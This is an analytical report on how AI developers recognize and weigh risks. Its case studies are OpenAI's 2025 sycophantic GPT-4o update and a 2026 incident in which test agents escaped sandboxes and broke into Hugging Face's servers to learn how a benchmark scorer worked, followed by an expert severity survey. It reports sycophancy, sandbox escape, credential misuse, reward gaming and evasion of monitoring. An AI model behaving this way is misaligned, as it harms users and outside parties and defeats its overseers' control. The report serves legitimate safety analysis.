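The same estimates show that the number of incidents can rise while a system becomes safer to use. Conversations about suicide or self-harm tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million, while the share with a poor reply fell from about 60% to a third. The number with a poor reply therefore rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Raw incident counts depend on how often people use a system, how often it harms them and how often someone reports the harm.

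### Estimating what every list misses

Researchers can sometimes use two incomplete lists to estimate how many items are missing from both. Biologists use this method, called *capture and recapture*, to count wild animals. For example, they catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch more and check how many have a mark.

Suppose two teams separately examine an AI system. One finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 hazards are on both lists. The smaller list contains half of the 40 hazards on the larger one. If the team that wrote it was equally good at finding all the other hazards, its 30 hazards are half of the total, so there are 60 altogether. In general, if the teams find $n_1$ and $n_2$ hazards and have $m$ in common, the estimated total is

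$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60.$$

Together the teams have found $40 + 30 - 20 = 50$ different hazards, so about 10 are missing.

This calculation assumes that a hazard found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the other team. The assumption fails when both teams test the system in the same way. Suppose both teams tested it for a week, and it has another 40 hazards that appear only after months of use. Their lists would be the same as before, so the estimate would still be 60. The true total would be 100, and the teams would have missed 50 hazards instead of 10.

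The estimate is also too low if some hazards are merely harder for everyone to find. Suppose a system has 100 obvious hazards, of which each team finds 60%, and 100 obscure ones, of which each finds 20%. Each team will find about 80 hazards, including about 40 that the other also finds, which gives an estimate of 160. Together they will have found about 120, so they will think about 40 are missing when the real number is about 80.

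Dividing the work between teams causes the opposite error. If one team looks mainly for bias and the other for security flaws, their lists will share few hazards and the estimate will be too high. Lists of 40 and 30 hazards with only 5 in common would give an estimated total of 240.

For AI, the greater danger seems to be an estimate that is too low. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on much the same news sources, according to Mengesha and colleagues, so we can learn little from their overlap about harms that never reach the news. Two safety teams at a company may likewise have read the same papers and used the same benchmarks. If researchers and company leaders share blind spots, as Dai suggests, a large overlap between their lists would make both lists look more complete than they are.

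Capture and recapture also estimates only the number of missing hazards. The 10 missing from the first example could all be trivial, or one could be worse than the 50 on the lists combined. A company could apply the method to severe hazards alone, but it would usually have too few for a reliable estimate. If one team found four severe hazards and the other found three, with two in common, the method would estimate six in total, with one missing. With only one in common, it would estimate 12, with six missing.

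### Frequency and severity

The comparison between model cards and incidents has the same limitation, because it counts how often a harm appears, regardless of severity. The AI Incident Database, for example, has one entry for a Google image search in which the first female "CEO" was a Barbie doll, and one for a Tesla on Autopilot that hit a parked fire truck and killed a woman.

The nearest thing to a comparison of severity comes from two of the narrower categories that Rao and colleagues used.

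| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 0.3% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human interests | 1.0% | 7.5% | 0.3% |

These potentially catastrophic risks appear far more often in the research literature than in model cards or reported incidents. If recognition means appearing in that literature, the table does not support the claim that recognized risks are less severe. It gives the claim more support if recognition means appearing in model cards, although many developers who write them publish small models that could not cause a catastrophe.

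Researchers may have exaggerated these dangers, or the dangers may not have led to many incidents yet. The record ended in January 2025, a year and a half before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Counting past incidents cannot settle how severe such risks are, though researchers can ask experts to judge. A type of disaster that kills 10,000 people once every 50 years, on average, causes as many deaths in the long run as an accident that kills 200 people every year. A ten-year record would contain ten of the accidents but would have about an 82% chance of containing none of the disasters.

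## The overly agreeable GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It then described in some detail how it had weighed a risk for which it had no figure, which counts of warnings and incidents can't show.

The update made the model sycophantic: it told users what they wanted to hear, and this went beyond flattery. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

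### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

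OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time and attributed the update's excessive agreeableness to too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account published on 2 May, OpenAI added that some of its own testers had had doubts before the release.

### What changed in training

OpenAI's training favours replies that score well on a weighted mix of *reward signals*. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

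Changes that are harmless separately could be harmful together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest reply gets 8 points from the main signal and 5 from users' ratings, while a flattering reply gets 6 and 9. If the ratings have weight $w$, the honest reply scores $8(1-w) + 5w$ and the flattering one $6(1-w) + 9w$, so the honest reply scores higher only when $w$ is below one third. If $w$ starts at zero, two changes that each add 0.2 would pass when tested separately, but together they would raise $w$ to 0.4, and training would favour flattery.

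### What the checks showed

OpenAI had four kinds of check before a release.

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly help for malicious users; also replies about suicide and health | No specific test for sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model feels in use | Some testers thought it felt "slightly off" |
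| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between replies, usage | Users seemed to like it |

The testers did not explicitly report sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether a few subjective impressions justified holding back an update with good test results. It released the update, citing the positive signals from users in the trial, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

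The trial was less independent of the training than it looked, because it measured whether people approved of the model's replies, and the update had trained the model partly on people's approval. If users tend to reward flattery, the same error affects both the training and the trial, and a more flattering model does better in each. A larger trial would have measured approval more precisely but would not have removed this error. Wentworth expected this pattern from human feedback, though here the ratings came from users instead of trained raters.

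The testers turned out to be right about this update, but OpenAI does not report how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they had similar doubts about most updates, overruling them was a reasonable policy that failed once. The account also comes from the company that made the mistake, and outsiders have no record of the discussion to check it against.

### Known, but without a number

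A year and a half earlier, Sharma, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, had measured sycophancy in five assistants, including two of OpenAI's, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, and GPT-4 was the least affected. The assistants also gave warmer feedback on an argument or a poem if the user claimed to have written it.

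"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" looked for a cause of sycophancy in 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. The paper's code and test questions were public, so OpenAI could have run the tests on its update.

Later work suggests the cause is less uniform. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the preferred replies in three collections of human comparisons were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the strongest preferences for agreement often came where agreement was appropriate. The 2023 research gave a reason to test the April update for sycophancy, but it was not enough to predict the result.

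People at OpenAI knew of the risk too. They had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and OpenAI had written in its Model Spec that models should avoid it. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company had not yet made that work part of its release process. The process also had no test for sycophancy, and even its tests for hallucination and deception served more to track progress than to stop a launch.

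Sycophancy was already a known risk, so this failure differs from overlooking a risk that nobody has thought of. OpenAI's leaders needed either a measure of sycophancy to compare with the good trial results or a rule that gave weight to their testers' unease.

Sycophancy could also have been measured, but the release process didn't include a test for it. The episode therefore supports a modified version of the claim that companies recognize measurable risks more readily, in which what matters is whether the release process measures the risk. One episode cannot establish a pattern, but it does show the mechanism operating inside a company, which a comparison of lists cannot.

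### Changes to the launch process

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems, including problems with personality and deception, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when user trials look good. It also planned to let some users opt in to testing a model early.

The new policy gives formal weight to non-numerical evidence. In the same month as the failed update, OpenAI had published five criteria for the severe risks it tracks, including that a risk be measurable. So the company now had a more flexible rule for a chatbot's personality than for severe risks. But outsiders can at least ask to see a test score, while they would struggle to verify that the company had listened to its testers.

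When training GPT-5, OpenAI had a grader rate replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main model, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. It also reports that in early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

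OpenAI also used this kind of score in training, so Wentworth's worry about hidden flaws applies to the score. The results from real conversations are more reassuring than the offline score, but they are less reassuring if a similar grader produced them. OpenAI doesn't say whether the graders differed.

### Emotional reliance as a late addition

A user can become dependent on a chatbot that never says anything obviously wrong. OpenAI uses the term *emotional reliance* for signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. When it launched GPT-5, OpenAI called emotional dependency and mental distress very important but hard to measure, partly because they seemed rare. It released the model without dedicated tests for emotional reliance or for delusions, psychosis and mania.

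OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) compares two versions of GPT-5 on difficult conversations. When the conversations were about emotional reliance, 51% of the 15 August version's replies were acceptable under OpenAI's policies, compared with 98% for the version released on 3 October. When they involved possible delusions, psychosis or mania, the figures were 27% and 93%.

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the older version was bound to score poorly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable answers on emotional reliance from the October model than from GPT-4o, a clear gain but much less than the near-elimination of failures in the automated test. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71%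 to 77% of the time about which answers were desirable.

OpenAI also estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that with more than 800 million weekly users, these shares come to 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

Small changes in a detector's accuracy can greatly change estimates of such rare events. Suppose that 1,500 people in a million are truly attached, and that a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag about 2,350 people, of whom about 1,000 are false alarms. If the false-alarm rate is 0.2% instead, it will flag about 3,350, and the problem will look more than 40% larger. The figures also don't show whether the chatbot caused the distress, since many people who talk to one in distress would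 have been in distress without it.

Plaintiffs have alleged in court that ChatGPT caused harm. OpenAI reported that a court had coordinated mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single California proceeding. Coordinating the cases does not settle whether any of the allegations are true.

In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models, but did not name a score that a model must reach. The tests have since become more realistic. For GPT-5.5, in April 2026, an AI played a troubled user over a long conversation, and graders examined every reply instead of only the last. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that this was useful where earlier tests had become too easy. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than its predecessor on such conversations, and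 includes a separate test of emotional reliance for users under 18.

### Sycophancy in 2026

Outside researchers still find plenty of sycophancy when they push models for long enough. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had an AI play a user who is confidently wrong and makes a new argument in every message, for up to 25 turns. The model failed if it asserted the user's false belief as its own view. One set of 100 conversations began with a question based on a factual error, and another with a request for advice based on a stereotype.

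| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The percentages cannot fall as turns are added, because a conversation that fails once is counted as failed from then on. Few real users would argue for 25 turns about a factual error, and Claude Sonnet 5 was both the judge and one of the models under test. But the size of the increase shows how much a five-turn test would miss. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors. DeepSeek's model correctly explained that they detect metal, but gave in on the twelfth turn. In its reasoning before that reply, it described its agreement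 as a lie.

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports less worrying results from Anthropic's own audit. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. The audit measures unprompted praise, agreement and apology, whereas Tang and colleagues applied steady pressure to a different model, so the results don't conflict. A company that looked only at the audit could believe it had nearly solved sycophancy when it had solved only the kind that appears without pressure.

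### Why OpenAI caught this failure quickly

OpenAI noticed the problem within three days of starting the release and had withdrawn the update about two days later. People recognized the problem quickly because a single absurdly flattering reply was enough to show it, millions of people could notice it, and the model had changed overnight, so the cause was clear. OpenAI also still had the previous version and could restore it.

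Emotional reliance is a slower problem in the same product. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and announced emotional reliance as a standard release test in October 2025, 17 months later. The April episode was partly responsible, since OpenAI named people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice as one of its biggest lessons. Without that conspicuous failure, OpenAI might have taken longer to add the test.

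Both problems were near-term, which counts against the idea that companies mainly miss risks far in the future. Their severity is harder to judge, because excessive praise is a nuisance to most users but could be dangerous to someone in a crisis, and OpenAI has not published an estimate of the harm done during those few days.

A harm that builds up over six months would be much harder to trace to an update. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, roughly one every ten weeks, so an affected user would have talked to two or three versions by the time anyone noticed. The usual measures might even improve as the harm grew, because someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot uses it more and may rate it highly.

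Withdrawing an update also prevents only further harm and cannot reverse a decision that a user made on the model's advice. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies. If the first visible sign of a fault is a disaster, the developer learns what it should have tested for after the damage is done.

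## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's test agents

The sycophantic update harmed people only after OpenAI had released it. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems during a safety test. A model that OpenAI never planned to release caused most of the damage.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can hack. In each task, an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI switches off some of its usual safeguards for such tests to measure a model's full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes that OpenAI had set up to keep them off the internet and, in this case, apart from one another.

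### The attack and its discovery

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model accounted for most of the activity. It was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's commercial models, and OpenAI had trained it to persist with difficult tasks and work with other agents. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The agents used software flaws together with login credentials that people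 had left exposed online, and told one another what they had found. OpenAI reports that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents began by trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Many agents already had an answer but expected the scorer to check how they had got it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

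Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, it attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents but did not know which model powered them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff traced an alert about unusual activity inside the company's network to the agents. A day later they found that the agents held credentials Hugging Face had already replaced in response to the attack. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July, eight days after the attack had ended.

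METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read much of the evidence with the help of AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. They focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier incidents in training. The evidence about what OpenAI knew beforehand comes mostly from OpenAI's own account.

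### What OpenAI knew before the break-in

| Date | What OpenAI had recognized | Did it trigger a safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Hacking ability, as a tracked category | Yes, before release at High; during development only at Critical |
| April 2025 | Agents undermining safeguards, as a research category | Not on its own, because it had no threshold |
| April 2025 | The chance that a skilled, autonomous model gets out of a test environment | No separate threshold |
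| February 2026 | High hacking ability in a model ready for release | Yes, for the released product |
| Some weeks before July 2026 | A long-running model getting out of its sandbox during internal use | Yes; OpenAI paused internal access, then restored it with more monitoring |
| Late May 2026 | Agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | No |
| 27 June 2026 | Suspicious network activity by agents in an ExploitGym test | Staff investigated but let the test continue |
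| 5 July 2026 | Agents' takeover of a shared internal service | Yes; staff took it offline, fixed known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |

The earlier incident with the long-running model closely resembled the break-in. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI told the model to post some results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then posted the results on a public website, because the task instructions mentioned that site. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on.

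OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour. Staff paused the model's internal use, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of checking each one separately. When they replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only minor ones.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day its staff connected their agents with the attack on Hugging Face. In it, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since it had restored access. That may well have been true of the internal use it was monitoring, but the team running ExploitGym either had not learned the lesson or had not changed how they ran it in response.

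The warnings of May and June show the same problem within a single series of events. One team saw the message board in late May. On 27 June the staff on call traced an alert to agents that were using the board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know about the board or understand its significance. So although people at OpenAI had noticed the hazard, those who could have stopped the tests did not recognize it as a risk to take into account. OpenAI now says some of these signals should have led to an earlier response.

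### Whether anyone was monitoring the model

The Next Web reported that monitoring "was not running on the model that escaped" because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. Taken literally, the claim about monitoring is too strong, since ordinary security tools were monitoring the network and raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July.

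The ExploitGym tests that led to the break-in ran without *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which other AI systems check the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI already used this monitoring for many of its large training runs and for most of its staff's use of coding agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had considered these its riskiest uses of AI, since they could combine advanced models with tools and access to sensitive systems.

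The difference mattered because the agents' reasoning was much more explicit than the network alerts. An alert showed staff that a test was producing odd traffic, which is unsurprising in a hacking test. In its reasoning, one agent noted that attacking a third party with a leaked credential was "arguably unauthorized" but continued towards its goal. Others read the same message board and refused to take part.

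OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This probably overstates how good the monitors are, because staff improved them afterwards to catch the kinds of behaviour their investigation had found. The alert would also have helped only if the team had acted on it, and on 27 June staff received an alert and let the test continue.

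Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored models use by OpenAI's estimate, so a company has a reason to reserve it for activities it considers dangerous. OpenAI's monitoring choices therefore show where it expected trouble, and it did not expect much from these tests.

### A known hazard at the wrong stage

OpenAI had anticipated this hazard. Its safety framework had tracked hacking for more than a year and warned that a model might escape from a test. The problem was when the rules applied. A model rated High needed safeguards before release, but only a model rated Critical needed them during development.

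OpenAI had no plans to release the research model, so the rule about release would never have applied. The rule about development didn't apply either, because the first model OpenAI placed at Critical was a different one, Astra, in September.

The framework partly covered the time before release. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic welcomed the 2025 version's attention to misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) during internal use, but noted that only hacking ability triggered safeguards against it, and found the planned safeguards inadequate. A research model as good at hacking as this one might have triggered them. In practice, capability tests had weaker protections than either the everyday use of models by staff or the sale of models to customers.

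At the time of the break-in, OpenAI already protected its customers from this behaviour much better than it protected outsiders from its own tests. It later wrote a test of how often a model tries to compromise surrounding systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its customers' models. The number of agents that attacked Hugging Face wouldn't necessarily have fallen from 700 by the same factor, because many joined in after reading one another's messages, and fewer messages would have meant fewer recruits.

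Safeguards that apply only after release can leave most of the remaining risk in testing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model without safeguards would cause an expected 10 units of harm during testing and 100 after release. If the safeguards prevent 95% of the harm after release, 5 units remain there and 10 in testing. Testing's share of the expected harm rises from 9% to 67%. If the company never releases the model, all of the expected harm comes from testing and internal use.

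The hazard that remained at OpenAI was therefore the same kind it had already dealt with, neither milder nor more severe, but at a stage with weaker rules. A list of risk categories would not reveal this gap, since hacking was on OpenAI's list the whole time.

### Whether it was just a security lapse

Many security specialists would see this as a familiar failure. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends isolating any system that runs untrusted code and tightly controlling credentials. It treats the attacker's speed and autonomy as new, but not its techniques. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that closely watching agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring".

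If they are right, the case provides little evidence about which risks companies recognize. OpenAI built sandboxes because it knew that agents might try to reach the internet. The sandboxes had flaws, the staff on call misjudged an alert, and a warning didn't reach the right people. A company can make these mistakes with any risk it has recognized.

The lapse let the agents get out, but their training may explain why they tried. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found two trends it had missed at the time. Agents had increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment, and some earned rewards for tasks they completed this way, which matters because training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The most serious kind of unauthorized communication between agents, such as sharing data, had also become more common as training went on.

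The tendency was not confined to one experimental model. OpenAI later built simulated tests from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which models could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in commercial use, tried to do so in 56% of the tests. ExploitGym scores had measured how well a model could hack, but not how often it would hack something it was supposed to leave alone.

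This fits the claim that companies recognize measurable risks more readily, but this risk was easier to measure than its place among the research categories suggested. OpenAI wrote a usable test of the inclination within weeks of the break-in. Before July, the company had treated the inclination as a subject for further research, and the test became urgent only after an attack on another company.

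Similar incidents elsewhere can support either reading. The Next Web reported that three of Anthropic's models had gained access to real organizations during misconfigured tests. Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked an outside system after a testing company made a configuration error, according to a news report on the website of US Rep. Ted Lieu's office. A configuration error is an ordinary security mistake, but the fact that three leading companies made serious mistakes at the same stage suggests that the industry had underestimated the danger of testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta came forward in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Some of these incidents may therefore have surfaced together because companies had started looking for them.

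On balance, the security reading explains most of the escape and much of the delay in stopping it. It is weaker at explaining why OpenAI ran the tests without its best monitoring, a decision Pachocki attributed to underestimating the model. The people who made that decision knew such a hazard existed but misjudged how likely it was in that setting.

The case counts against the claim that recognized risks are less severe, because OpenAI had described this risk and considered it potentially catastrophic. The damage, however, was far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site, and Fortune (2026) quotes Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of METR's investigators, is more alarmed and calls the incident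 a major warning shot and possibly the last.

OpenAI listed undermining safeguards as one of its research categories in April 2025. Fifteen months later, agents were working around the company's controls on a large scale, which makes it harder to see loss of control as a distant problem.

### The pauses that followed

OpenAI began stopping its ExploitGym tests on 19 July, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, its next major model.

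On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused *reinforcement learning* for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks for rewards. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Forlini reported that the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", so the break-in was not the only cause. Without Astra's results, the pause might have been shorter or not happened at all.

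OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August under stricter security requirements, and four days later announced that Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI now said that such a model could cause severe harm if a malicious person used it for an attack or if it took unauthorized actions by itself. It said the second risk applied to internal development as well as release. This closed much of the gap that the research model had exposed, at least for models at Critical.

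These events partly support Dai's assumption that leaders wait while a serious problem looks unsolved, which some readers doubted. Once the problem was visible, OpenAI's leaders stopped some of their most valuable work, at what they described as great cost. But the pause lasted only weeks, and smaller training runs and commercial products continued during it.

Astra did not try to attack the surrounding systems in the simulated tests that had caught GPT-5.6 Sol. This was good evidence that OpenAI had reduced one known form of the problem, but weaker evidence about other forms, because OpenAI had built the tests around a past incident.

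*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that an agent in a training run on 20 September contacted an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) instead links the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Either way, two months of work on isolation had not been enough, which is a further problem for the view that OpenAI needed only better isolation.

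### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

This is the clearest evidence so far that a severe risk can stop a release even if it is hard to measure, since a company that acted only on its most measurable risks would have released the model. The reported problem was how the model behaved, whereas the framework's thresholds mainly concern what a model can do. The problem was also much closer to undermining safeguards than to anything OpenAI tracked in 2025.

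However, the reported reason was still a test result, and by September OpenAI had tests for this behaviour that it had lacked in June. It had also begun to count unauthorized actions as a route to severe harm from models at Critical, so the risk may have entered the decision through hacking, a category that OpenAI already tracked. As Dai would expect, OpenAI's leaders held back once the problem was legible. But it took the break-in to make it legible, after written warnings, an earlier escape and two months of signs inside the company had failed to stop the tests. OpenAI was fortunate that the agents broke into Hugging Face only to get a better score.

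## Expert rankings of severity, compared with what companies track

The break-in at Hugging Face involved a severe risk that OpenAI already knew about. To find out whether companies generally leave out severe risks, researchers need severity ratings for many risks, both tracked and untracked. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports such ratings from 272 experts. Here, a recognized risk is one that companies track in their safety frameworks, and the experts' ratings stand in for true severity.

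### How the experts rated the risks

A *Delphi study* is a survey in several rounds. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the others. Sharing reasons can clear up disagreements that come only from reading a question differently.

Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Participants came from 37 countries and mostly worked in universities or other research organizations. Only nine said they worked at a company building the most advanced AI. Participants rated 24 risk domains from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which also represented researchers' views in the comparison with model cards. Each expert rated only the domains they said they knew, so 34 to 163 people rated each domain.

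For each domain, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) to show how likely each was over the next five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The main scenario was "business as usual", in which companies and governments add no further measures against AI risks.

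On average, experts gave 18 of the 24 domains at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. The table shows the five domains with the highest mean severity. Its last column compares them with OpenAI's tracked categories and with the risk areas that Stelling and colleagues found at most other companies.

| Risk domain | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | In company frameworks? |
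|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (17–26%) | Partly |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12–22%) | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15–28%) | Mostly |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12–25%) | No |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (9–18%) | No, though companies test for it |

The order within the five means little, because the scores are so close. Mean severity is also a poor guide to expected harm, because the levels are very unevenly spaced. A substantial outcome kills up to 99 people and a severe one up to a million. A risk that is equally likely to have a substantial or a severe outcome has a mean severity of 3.5, and so does a risk with a 75% chance of a substantial outcome and a 25% chance of a catastrophic one. But if substantial, severe and catastrophic outcomes kill 10 people, 10,000 people and 2 million people respectively, the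 second risk has about 100 times as many expected deaths.

The chance of catastrophe is therefore more informative than mean severity, and using it would change the ranking. AI pursuing its own goals against human interests had roughly a 17% chance of catastrophe, higher than false information, but was not in the top five by mean severity.

### How much weight the probabilities can bear

If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be $1 - 0.9^{18}$, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way, because the experts did not estimate a combined probability and catastrophes in different domains are likely to be correlated.

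The individual figures may also be too high. Some participants volunteered, and people who choose to study a risk may worry about it more than others. Even in a scenario with practical, cost-effective safety measures, all 24 domains stayed above 5%, including exposure to toxic content. People who have to spread 100 points over five levels may put a few on every level, which would inflate the small probabilities.

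The financial threshold is much easier to reach than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion but raised it after a trial run because some AI risks already cause more damage than that every year. If an expert added up losses over the five years, $20 billion a year would still count as a catastrophe.

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but they used stricter definitions. One counted only disasters that killed about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a standard loose enough to treat estimates of 2% and 20% as consistent.

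Such errors distort comparisons between domains less if they affect all domains equally, but they may not, because a different group of specialists judged each domain. Saeri and colleagues also suspect that experts could picture a catastrophic attack more easily than a catastrophic change in society, which would bias the rankings towards the risks that companies already track.

### What companies cover

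The domain of dangerous capabilities covers eight abilities that could lead to mass harm. OpenAI tracks three of them: developing weapons, hacking and doing AI research. Its research categories include deception, self-proliferation and part of situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. OpenAI has removed persuasion from the framework, and political strategy has no category of its own.

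Companies cover most of the domain of weapons and cyberattacks. It also includes autonomous weapons, though, which OpenAI does not track.

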